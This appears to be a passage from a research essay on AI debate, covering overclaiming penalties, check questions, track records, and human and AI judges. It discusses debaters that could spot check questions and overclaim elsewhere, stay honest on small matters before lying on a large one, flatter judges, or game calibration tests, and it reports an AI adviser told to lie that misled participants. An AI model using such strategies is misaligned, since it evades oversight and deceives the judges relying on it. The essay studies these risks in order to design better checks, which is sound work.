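The earlier model of confidence as a pledge weighed a debater's gain from overclaiming, G, against its loss if exposed, L. With check questions, the debater can gain only on the real questions, because the organisers already know the answers to the others. If q now stands for the share of questions that are checks, and w for the chance that an overconfident claim is wrong, overclaiming pays when

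(1 − q) × G > q × w × L

Suppose one question in ten is a check, the debater's overconfident claims are wrong 40% of the time, and the gain from a successful overclaim, G, is 1. Overclaiming then brings an average gain of 0.9 per question and an average loss of 0.04 × L, where L is the penalty when a check catches a wrong claim. To deter overclaiming, L has to be more than 22.5 times G.

If the debater recognises 80% of the check questions and answers those candidly, it can still be caught on only 2% of all questions. Its average loss then falls to 0.008 × L, and the penalty has to exceed 112.5.

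| Share of questions that are checks | Penalty needed if the debater recognises no checks | Penalty needed if it recognises 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 22.5 | 112.5 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 12.5 |

If the debater recognises 80% of the checks, the necessary penalty is five times as large, and if it recognises 95%, the penalty is 20 times as large. No penalty is large enough if the debater recognises all of them, so it matters a great deal whether models can tell check questions from real ones. Higher stakes also raise the necessary penalty. If the debater knows that a lie about the pipe coating is worth 30, the penalty at a 10% check rate has to exceed 675, even if the checks are perfectly disguised.

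Organisers can't simply set a very large penalty, because honest debaters are sometimes wrong too. If the fine were 112.5 for every wrong claim made with high confidence, a debater that is 90% sure, and is right 90% of the time, would lose 0.1 × 0.1 × 112.5 per question on average, or about 1.13. That is more than the 0.9 it gains by speaking up, so it would do better to pretend to be unsure. Organisers can reduce this problem by penalising the gap between stated confidence and results over many claims instead of fining each mistake.

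Research on peer grading, in which students mark one another's work, suggests that it would be a mistake to reward debaters for agreeing with other models, even though good check questions take a lot of work to produce. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019) analyses schemes that reward graders for agreeing with one another. Graders can earn these rewards without doing the work, for example by all basing their marks on something superficial. In the alternative scheme, a teaching assistant marks a few assignments chosen at random, and graders are rewarded for matching those marks and receive a fixed amount for the other assignments. In the paper's analysis, this simpler scheme gave stronger incentives for honest effort than a large class of agreement-based schemes, and needed fewer trusted marks.

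### A penalty needs a future

In the reputation models, the penalty L is the influence an adviser loses later. If each future debate is worth 1 to a debater, a penalty above 22.5 requires the judge to ignore the debater in at least 23 later debates, and a penalty above 112.5 requires at least 113. Near the end of a series, too few debates remain for penalties that large. In Morris's model, advisers stop protecting their reputations in the last meeting, and Cooper and colleagues show that the kind of restraint they study must break down before the final round.

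Human advisers usually have a future client or job to lose if they overclaim. For an AI debater, organisers can use a penalty during training instead. They subtract it from the debater's reward as soon as a check question exposes an overclaim, so training makes overclaiming less likely. This works even if the debater doesn't foresee the consequences or care about its reputation.

The way organisers calculate the reward affects what the debater learns. If they reward each debate separately and the judge starts afresh every time, the debater can't build trust in one debate and exploit it in another. If they reward the total over a long series in which the judge's trust carries over, training could teach the debater to be honest about small matters and lie about a large one. A calibration penalty in every debate would reduce the reward for doing this, but only if some check questions look as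 important as the pipe coating. Otherwise the debater could learn that nobody checks the lies that would earn it the most reward.

A debater whose parameters are fixed after training can't learn from further penalties, but organisers can still use its record to decide whether to keep it. Morris's client benefits similarly from finding out which kind of adviser he has. This use of the record works even if the debater is indifferent to being replaced. But it removes a debater only after a failure is exposed, so it offers little protection against one that has behaved well on every check and lies for the first time about the pipes. The city could coat a single district first, which would limit the damage and make the lie less valuable.

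## What judges learn from an adviser's record, with and without feedback

A track record can deter a bluffer, or help a hostile debater build trust, only if judges act on it. The witness experiments suggest that judges would, but the students' preference for the overconfident stock adviser suggests that they might not. Experiments that varied what people learned about outcomes explain much of this difference, and several of them used AI advisers.

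### Guessing weights from photographs

Sah and colleagues tried to explain why earlier researchers had disagreed. They asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs that showed only the head and shoulders. Participants spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound bands, read an adviser's estimate and then revised their own. They knew the adviser had seen full-body photographs, and accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100.

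With 14 bands to choose from, an adviser can be right while stating only 30% confidence. That can't happen on a yes-or-no question, where giving one answer 30% means giving the other 70%. The researchers could therefore vary confidence and accuracy separately and include an adviser who was always right but never sure.

In the first study, each of 184 participants had one of four invented advisers. The adviser stated either about 95% confidence or about 30%, and was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants saw the true weight after each one. For five more photographs, the adviser was always right but stated no confidence, and participants got no feedback. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the distance towards the advice that a participant moved:

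Reliance = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from an adviser and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds, a reliance of 0.75.

When participants rated their advisers' credibility at the end, the confident adviser who had been wrong scored lowest, at 2.23, compared with 2.84 for the unsure adviser who had been wrong. Among advisers who had been right, the confident one scored slightly higher (4.00 compared with 3.67). These ratings fit the presumption of calibration. But an adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how much participants relied on the advice. They moved 84% of the way towards advisers who had been right and 54% of the way towards those who had been wrong.

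Confident mistakes therefore hurt an adviser's reputation somewhat, but they reduced the adviser's influence no more than less confident mistakes did. Ignoring confidence made sense for the last five photographs, where advisers didn't state any, but the researchers found the same pattern in the first five. Giving a verdict in a debate is more like relying on advice than rating an adviser, so a debater that bluffs may lose no more debates than one that is wrong equally often but admits its doubts. Even advisers whose records contained only mistakes moved participants about halfway toward their advice, perhaps because participants knew these advisers had seen better photographs.

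The second study tested what happens when outcomes are missing or expensive. Another 377 people judged five photographs each. Some learned for free how close the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph, half of what a perfect answer earned.

| Feedback | Moved towards a confident adviser | Moved towards an unsure adviser | Did it matter whether the adviser was right? |
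| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 72% | 63% | Yes (82% if right, 53% if wrong) |
| None | 93% | 60% | No (77% if right, 79% if wrong) |
| One ticket per photograph | 77% | 54% | No significant difference |

With free feedback, the confident adviser's small advantage could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, participants moved nearly all the way towards whatever a confident adviser said. They rated the confident adviser's credibility at only 3.54, compared with 4.41 among people who had seen the correct answers, yet they relied on the advice about as much as those people did. Similarly, a city official might say that an untested debater deserves caution and still side with it.

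Participants who could buy feedback did so only 22% of the time. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Participants who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards an unsure one, while buyers moved equally far towards both. Sah and colleagues caution that participants chose whether to buy, so buyers may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

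Participants had some reason to limit the feedback they bought. It arrived only after their final answer, so buying it for the last photograph could not improve any guess. But checking a confident adviser can reveal far more than checking an unsure one. In the earlier example of a judge who suspected a bluffer, one false claim at 99% lowered the judge's trust from 90% to 18%, while one at 65% barely changed it. Judges who choose their own checks will tend to skip the ones that could most change their minds, because paying to check a confident adviser seems wasteful if the adviser is probably right. Organisers should therefore decide which claims to check and show judges the results unasked.

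Sah and colleagues also offer reasons why Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident stock adviser even after seeing the outcomes. The students made no forecasts of their own and did not appear to have money at stake, so they may have paid less attention. The two advisers were also fairly similar. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and the overconfident one added 15 points, saying 80% where the other said 65%. That overconfidence is much harder to notice than that of an adviser who claims 95% and is wrong every time. Telling a debater that deserves 90% confidence from one that deserves 75% is closer to the students' task.

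### Five conversations with an AI adviser

A debater can state a number, but it can also give reasons, answer objections and explain away doubts. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from an adviser's record when the adviser can argue its case in conversation.

In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The adviser was usually an AI model, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants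 changed their minds.

The experiments differed as follows:

- **Experiment 1** gave 123 students the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had felt very unsure about.
- **Experiment 2** repeated this with 128 students but gave no feedback.
- **Experiment 3** randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always arguing for something false. Half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming an answer.
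- **Experiment 4** compared AI advisers with human ones. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback, and the fifth question was one they had felt sure about, whether or not they were right.

The table shows the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
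| 1: feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Some participants would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in the original answer. It falls from one half for someone with no confidence to zero for someone completely certain. In Experiment 1, participants' average confidence in their original answer to the fifth question was 21%, so about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3 it was 95%, so only about 3% would have.

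Without feedback, people learned almost nothing from four consecutive wrong answers. In Experiment 3, 48% of one group and 38% of the other gave up a correct answer that they had been almost sure of. This is serious harm, even though it affected less than half of each group. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the adviser that was always wrong.

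Participants without feedback could often sense that a particular argument was weak. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But they didn't treat their doubts as evidence about the adviser, so they started the next conversation as trusting as before.

Feedback fixed this, but it also made the reliable adviser more dangerous. The final answer in Experiment 3 was always false, and the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of people to give up the correct answer when they had seen that record confirmed, compared with 38% when they had not. Four honest answers were enough for the adviser's lie to work. A judge who learns quickly from a record is protected against a debater that is careless throughout, but is more easily deceived by one that tells the truth until a lie is useful.

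Feedback also gave the least protection to people who knew the least about the answer. In Experiment 1, where participants had little idea of the answer, 61% still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. Experiment 3, where participants started out almost certain, was the only one in which the always-wrong adviser's influence was no greater than chance could plausibly explain. The city official in the pipe coating dispute is more like the participants in Experiment 1.

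The one-line messages help to separate the effect of the record from the effect of the argument. With feedback, 25% of students followed a message from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Conversations persuaded many more people than the messages did, but a good record did not clearly add more to the effect of conversations than to that of messages. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may simply learn how well a source's answers predict the truth, as they would with any other signal. If so, an eloquent debater would still persuade more people than a less eloquent one with the same record.

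Records mattered more for AI advisers than for human ones in Experiment 4. Having a perfect record rather than a mixed one raised the AI advisers' success rate from 55% to 90%, while the difference for human advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Overall, the AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI model recognised it. Most witness and adviser studies used human advisers, so they may understate how strongly judges would respond to an AI debater's record.

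In most of the experiments, trust in the AI model started high and fell as people saw its errors. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, AI advisers persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them. If judges of AI debates also start with high trust, a new debater doesn't need to earn it, and a track record is mainly useful for reducing it.

Participants were poor at working out why an adviser had been wrong. In Experiment 1, people advised by the always-wrong adviser gave nearly the same rating to "it made errors" (5.7 out of 7) and "someone told it to argue for a wrong answer" (5.9). A judge who can't tell ignorance from deceit will struggle to apply the previous section's advice, because a careless debater makes mistakes across all its answers, while a hostile one makes them only on the answers that matter.

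The designs differ from debate in several ways. Nobody argued against the adviser, the adviser did not have to give probabilities for its answers, and its record covered only five conversations. In a debate, an opponent could point out that the other debater had been wrong four times running. But real debaters are unlikely to be wrong every time, so their records will be harder to interpret.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

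People can sometimes judge an adviser without learning the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which participants guessed the dates of historical events and, without feedback, adapted to the quality of the advice. Someone who doesn't know the exact year of the US Constitution can still tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is unreliable.

In another study they describe, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This works when people are usually right themselves. Suppose a judge who is right with probability j and an adviser who is right with probability a answer yes-or-no questions independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

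Chance of agreement = ja + (1 − j)(1 − a)

The table compares a good adviser, a weak one and one that always repeats the judge's opinion.

| How often the judge is right alone | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with one who is right 60% of the time | Agreement with one who copies the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
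| 40% | 42% | 48% | 100% |

A judge who is right 70% of the time can tell the good adviser from the weak one by counting agreements, though a 30-point difference in accuracy shrinks to a 12-point difference in agreement. A judge who is only guessing learns nothing this way. If a subject is misleading enough that the judge is usually wrong, the weaker adviser agrees more often and looks better. However accurate the judge is, the copier agrees more often than either adviser, although it is never right more often than the judge.

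This may be why participants in Experiment 2 learned so little. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant got half of them wrong, and the adviser agreed with the participant on half, whatever its record. Participants therefore couldn't judge the adviser by how often it agreed with them. People might do better in ordinary life, where they ask about things they partly understand.

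But debate is meant for questions that the judge can't settle, so the judge will often be near the bottom rows of the table. Two debaters with opposing answers also can't both agree with the judge. If the city official already believes that the coating will hold, the debater arguing that it won't crack will seem more sensible before either debater has offered any evidence. After several such debates, the official's trust in each debater would partly reflect the official's own opinions.

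Debaters could exploit a judge's reliance on agreement. A model that can guess the judge's opinion from earlier verdicts or the wording of the question could support that opinion whenever it is free to choose a side. If its side is assigned, it could still agree with the judge on minor points. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success in the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed. Check questions remove the need to rely on agreement, because their outcome doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

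### Overstating by ten points

Judges can easily catch an adviser who is always wrong once they see the correct answers. Debaters are more likely to overstate their confidence moderately than to be wrong every time. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice moderate overconfidence.

Participants looked at photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco and guessed the city. An AI system then gave its answer with a confidence figure, and participants could change theirs. The system was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. Everyone did ten practice photographs, answered questions about the system and then did 30 more without feedback.

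In the first experiment, the 126 participants got no feedback during practice either. In the second, another 126 got what the researchers call trust calibration support. Before practice, a message told them whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During practice, they learned the right answer after each photograph, and at the end they saw the system's overall accuracy.

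| System's average confidence (it was right 70% of the time) | Participants who described its calibration correctly, without → with support | Gain in accuracy from using it, without → with support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 29% → 76% | 6.5 → 7.0 points |
| 70% | no significant difference | 11.9 → 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% → 74% | 7.2 → 8.0 points |

Only about a quarter of the unaided participants noticed the system's overconfidence, and most thought its confidence figures were about right. With support, about three quarters recognised it, but this barely helped them use the system. They followed fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy gain rose only slightly, by an amount well within chance.

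The support combined feedback with an explicit label, so the experiment can't show which of them made people notice the miscalibration. The label was probably the main reason. A system that states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time gets, on average, seven answers right out of ten instead of eight. A perfectly calibrated system with 80% confidence would get seven or fewer right about one time in three. Ten practice photographs therefore gave participants little chance of detecting the problem for themselves.

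The label also seems to have made participants more distrustful in general. Their trust in the accuracy of the overconfident system's answers fell from 5.22 without support to 4.42 with it, although the system was just as accurate in both experiments. The message may have contributed to this by giving the example of a system that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But participants apparently took any mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a sign of a bad system. Trust in the underconfident system's answers also fell, from 4.99 to 4.42, even though the message had told those participants that their system was better than it claimed.

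It would have been more sensible for people who learned that a system overstates its confidence by ten points to subtract ten points and otherwise trust it as before. Showing the judge only the corrected figure might avoid the distrust that a label such as "overconfident" causes, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. They also ran the two experiments one after the other instead of randomly assigning people to them, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

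An AI's advice can be much less useful when its miscalibrated confidence is left uncorrected. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI system's recommendations. Participants' accuracy rose by 20% when the system's confidence figures were well calibrated, compared with 2% when they were not. People accepted wrong recommendations given with high confidence and rejected right ones given with low confidence. A judge can likewise be misled by an overconfident debater that is wrong or disregard an underconfident one that is right.

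### Learning from fifty outcomes

People can learn from longer experience what a label didn't teach them. In each of 50 trials in an experiment by Li and Steyvers, participants judged whether an overconfident AI's answer was right and then learned whether it was. In the first ten trials, they accepted 62% of the wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. They had learned to discount the AI's confidence figures without rejecting all its answers.

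This was easier than with the city photographs because the AI's resolution was very high. Participants also had no opinion of their own to fall back on, because the researchers had secretly made the two groups of dots they were supposed to compare equal in number. The people guessing cities could return to their first answer when they stopped trusting the system, and often did.

The researchers estimated that participants initially believed an AI stating 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time. Participants also expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy, and this belief was hard to change. Another group saw an AI that was usually wrong when it expressed high confidence and usually right when it expressed low confidence. These participants' accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of them were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with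 fewer than 15% of participants in the other groups.

Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the confidence figures. Their sensitivity w in the earlier log-odds formula had dropped to about zero. Successful learners had reached −2.15, which means that they treated high confidence as a warning. Real debaters can also be less accurate when they are more confident. The AI agents that debated whether evidence supported statements were right less often when they stated 90% or more than when they stated 60% to 70%. A judge shown only the raw results might take a long time to believe that pattern, and might never use it.

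### How long distrust lasts

The experiments described so far kept each adviser's behaviour constant. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when an AI system makes several confident mistakes and then behaves well again.

Participants saw 60 questions with the system's answers and confidence. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers. For each question, participants decided whether the system was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision and then learned the outcome. One group saw a system whose confidence was a good guide throughout. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more like the first ten.

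After the five mistakes, participants bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the group that had seen none. They were also worse at telling when the system was right (78% compared with 89%) and earned about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Five correct answers given with very low confidence reduced trust less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question.

The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes. In the table, the later questions are those after the 40th.

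| Confident mistakes in a row | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet on later questions | Correct decisions on later questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single confident mistake lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be chance. This is encouraging for honest debaters, because even a calibrated debater will sometimes be wrong when it says 95%. In the witness stories, one conspicuous error was enough to turn people against a confident speaker. The participants here had already seen ten answers whose confidence was a good guide to accuracy, and they seem to have weighed the mistake against those answers.

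Three or more mistakes had a lasting effect on bets, which hardly recovered even after 25 or more good answers. Participants who had seen five mistakes eventually became almost as good at judging the system from its confidence as those who had seen none, but they were less willing to bet on their judgment. Bets are an imperfect measure of trust, since someone can also bet heavily that the system is wrong.

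Slow recovery of trust is useful for punishing bluffers, because a debater that expects to be distrusted for dozens of debates has a stronger incentive not to overclaim. But if the organisers retrain a debater to be better calibrated, judges who remember the old version may keep ignoring good advice. Organisers could give the new version a new name and a new record, but a debater that could change its name at will could escape the consequences of overclaiming.

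### AI judges and a few verified claims

All the judges in these experiments were people. An AI judge would have some advantages, since it could look up every past claim in a record and calculate the debater's accuracy at each level of confidence. But it could still draw bad conclusions from little evidence, as AI judges did in the April 2026 debates about invented countries. Letting the larger judge check one or two claims raised the dishonest debater's win rate from 1.9% to as much as 9.4%, while letting the judge check twenty reduced the rate to zero.

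The rise in the dishonest debater's wins, from about six to about thirty, is fairly solid because the results for no checks, one check and two checks each cover 318 debates. The result for twenty checks is much weaker because it covers only 39. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning were still 1.9%, as it was with no checks, it would lose all 39 almost half the time, so many checks may leave the judge no better off than having none.

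The checking model caused part of the harm. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the checking model had rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the description stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description stated only that the penalty had been paid, so the correct answer was that the text didn't address the point. The checking model answered no, and the judge held this against the honest debater.

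In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge instead misused a correct answer, treating a true but irrelevant claim as support for the dishonest debater's whole argument. The smaller judge was a weak model even by the standards of early 2026, and the larger one made this mistake less often, so a stronger judge might avoid it. A better checking model would remove many of the larger judge's errors.

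These judges were checking claims within a debate, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about track records. Wrong answers could still do similar damage to a track record. If the organisers' answer key is wrong, an honest debater's record will show a confident error that it never made. The judges also chose which claims to check, as did the people buying feedback on their advisers, and both groups often chose badly.

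## How many checked questions it takes, and which tests can be fooled

Even a judge who uses records sensibly learns little from a short one. In the earlier example, Debater A gave 90% confidence on each of 20 claims and got 15 right. A calibrated debater would make five or more errors about 4% of the time by chance, so A's five errors are grounds for suspicion. But if A's true rate is 75%, A will make five or more errors in only 59% of 20-claim runs, and the organisers will miss the problem in the other 41%.

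### Telling 90% from 75%

Suppose the organisers want a rule that wrongly accuses a calibrated debater no more than 5% of the time and catches an overconfident one 80% of the time. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. The number of checked claims they need is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the confidence the debater states, p₁ is how often it is right, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve points for 5% and 80%. For a debater that says 90% and is right 75% of the time, the bracket comes to (0.494 + 0.364) / 0.15, or 5.72, and squaring it gives about 33 questions. If the debater is right 85% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the number of questions rises to about 250.

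For small samples, the formula slightly underestimates how many claims are needed. With 33 claims, the organisers would have to object at seven or more errors, which catches the 75% debater three times in four. With 40 claims, objecting at eight or more errors would catch it 82% of the time and wrongly accuse a calibrated debater 4% of the time.

A judge can also keep running odds. Each correct claim multiplies the odds that the debater's true rate is 75% and not 90% by 0.75/0.90, or 0.83. Each error multiplies them by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. Debater A's 15 correct claims and five errors therefore give odds of 6.3 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the average evidence from one claim by a debater that is right 75% of the time is

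0.75 × ln(0.75/0.90) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.092

The unit of evidence is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3 nats, which requires about 32 checked claims.

| How often a "90%" claim is true | Claims needed for the 5% test with 80% power | Evidence per claim (nats) | Claims needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
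| 75% | 33 | 0.092 | 32 |
| 80% | 69 | 0.044 | 67 |
| 85% | about 250 | 0.012 | 245 |

If one question in ten is a check and a debater makes one 90% claim per question, it takes 330 debates to collect the 33 checked claims needed to detect a 15-point exaggeration, and 2,500 debates to collect the 250 needed to detect a five-point one. AI debaters can argue that many, but the organisers have to start a new record whenever they retrain one. A record of practical length can therefore show that a debater exaggerates by 15 points, but it will rarely show whether one exaggerates by five.

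### Claims from the same debate

Organisers could save effort by checking several claims in each debate, but those claims often depend on the same assumption. A debater might say, with 90% confidence in each claim, that a coating will bond to old iron, survive cold winters and outlast the rubber seals. If all three claims assume that ageing in the laboratory matches ageing underground, and it doesn't, all three may be wrong. A judge who treated five such errors as independent would multiply the running odds by 2.5 five times, to 98 to 1, because of a single mistaken assumption.

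Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with a simple formula:

Number of independent claims = total claims / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of checked claims per debate and r is the correlation between their outcomes. The table shows what it takes to match 33 independent claims with five checked claims per debate.

| Correlation within a debate | Checked claims needed | Debates needed |
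| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 73 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 112 | 23 |
| 1 | 165 | 33 |

Checking more claims from the same debate soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.3, a single debate never provides more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent claims, however many the organisers check. Until they have enough data to estimate the correlation, counting debates is safer than counting claims.

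### Calibration in a forecasting tournament

The best evidence on the stability of people's calibration comes from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed, and regularly received Brier scores as feedback.

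On average, they were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. In the first month, confidence averaged 59.0% and accuracy 57.0%. In the last month of the third year, the figures were 76.4% and 76.1%. People with one, two and three years of experience were about equally well calibrated. An hour of training reduced overconfidence among people working alone from 4.3 points to 2.0, and the benefit lasted all year.

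These are averages over many people, and individuals varied much more. Among untrained people working alone, overconfidence had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Part of that spread was luck, because the average forecaster answered only 65 questions. With that many questions, chance alone would give equally calibrated people a standard deviation of about six points, and with fewer it would be larger. It would take about 3,200 questions to show that one person was overconfident by the tournament's average of two points. The stable averages are good evidence that calibration can last, but a record of 65 questions is much weaker evidence of one person's calibration.

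The same forecasters were badly overconfident in their most confident forecasts. They said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and were right in only 84% of those. Forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time. Organisers should therefore examine a debater's most confident claims separately, which takes fewer checks than most comparisons. If a debater says 99% and is right 84% of the time, each checked claim gives an average of 0.31 nats of evidence against the stated 99%, so about ten independent claims give odds of 20 to 1 against it.

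Moore and colleagues point out that their forecasters had less to gain from bold assertions than experts who appear in the media. A debater trained to win has more to gain than the forecasters did, so its calibration may be less stable than theirs unless training also rewards calibration.

### Calibrated and useless

A debater can earn a perfect calibration record without knowing anything about the individual questions. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first has any resolution, meaning that the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones.

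The Brier score distinguishes them, because it is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated figure and how often claims at that figure prove true. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among claims given the same figure. Better resolution lowers it. If a share f of the claims at some figure prove true, those claims contribute f(1 − f) to the refinement score. Both forecasters have a calibration score of 0, but the one who always says 50% has a refinement score of 0.25 and the other has 0. Debater A's Brier score of 0.21 is the sum of 0.0225 for calibration and 0.1875 for refinement. The 0.1875 is the score that remained after the judge learned to read A's 90% as 75%.

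Suppose 20 out of 100 pipe coatings crack within ten years. A debater that gives every coating a 20% chance of cracking has a calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.16. Another debater says 60% for 20 coatings, of which 12 crack, and 10% for the other 80, of which 8 crack. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its refinement score is 0.12. Only the second debater helps the city choose a coating, because the first gives just the overall average, which the city could look up. If training rewarded calibration alone, a debater could easily earn the reward by always stating the base rate, a strategy that Cooke's information score guards against.

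Scoring refinement alone would be no better. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain on every wet day and 75% on every dry day has a perfect refinement score, because the figures separate the days completely. A debater could also get a perfect refinement score by never stating the same figure twice, since a group of one claim can't have mixed outcomes. Organisers can prevent this by limiting debaters to a short list of figures, but they should compare total scores.

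The choice of scoring rule can still decide which of two calibrated debaters looks better. Suppose half of all claims are true and both debaters are perfectly calibrated. Debater X always says 80% or 20%, while debater Y says 100% or 0% on two fifths of the claims and 50% on the rest. Y has the better Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.16, but a judge who only has to pick the more likely answer would be right 80% of the time with X and 70% with Y. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that good calibration under the Brier score carries over to every other bounded proper scoring rule, but an advantage in refinement may not. Organisers should choose a rule that reflects the decision the judge has to make, and choose it before they see the records.

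Correcting a debater's probabilities comes with a stronger guarantee. In their earlier paper, Foster and Hart prove that a method much like histogram binning, updated after every outcome, removes the whole calibration score from the Brier score in the long run and keeps the forecaster's expertise. This holds even if an adversary picks both the forecasts and the outcomes, but it covers only the average over a long series.

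### Passing a test without knowing anything

The debater that states the base rate at least has to know it. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing can become well calibrated on any sequence of outcomes by choosing forecasts partly at random.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example of how a forecaster could manipulate a track record when the test only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecaster says 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative, and 0% when it is positive. This keeps the total within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain. If the weather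 alternates, starting with rain, this forecaster passes the test despite being completely wrong every day after the first.

Checking each stated figure separately would catch that trick, but Foster and Vohra's result applies to this stricter test too. The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who controlled the weather could defeat any fixed rule by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 points out.

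Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), sketches a proof that treats forecasting as a game against such an opponent:

1. The forecaster chooses from a limited list of figures, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. The forecaster loses more the worse the calibration score is.
2. Suppose the opponent first has to announce a strategy for choosing the weather, which may involve chance. The forecaster can work out the probability of rain each day, round it to the nearest figure on the list and be nearly calibrated.
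3. The minimax theorem of game theory states that, in a game like this, a player who may randomise can do as well by moving first as by moving second. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that keeps the expected calibration score low whatever the opponent does.
4. A strategy that works against every opponent also works on real weather, which nobody controls.

The same argument shows that many other tests can be fooled. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that if a test never rejects someone who states the true probabilities, a forecaster can pass it on any sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests with no limit on the length of the record, including versions of the calibration and likelihood tests. Shmaya proved that someone ignorant of the true probabilities can fool every "Borel" test of a single forecaster,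 a class that includes practically any rule an organiser could write down.

Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem depends on three assumptions, and organisers of debates can weaken each of them:

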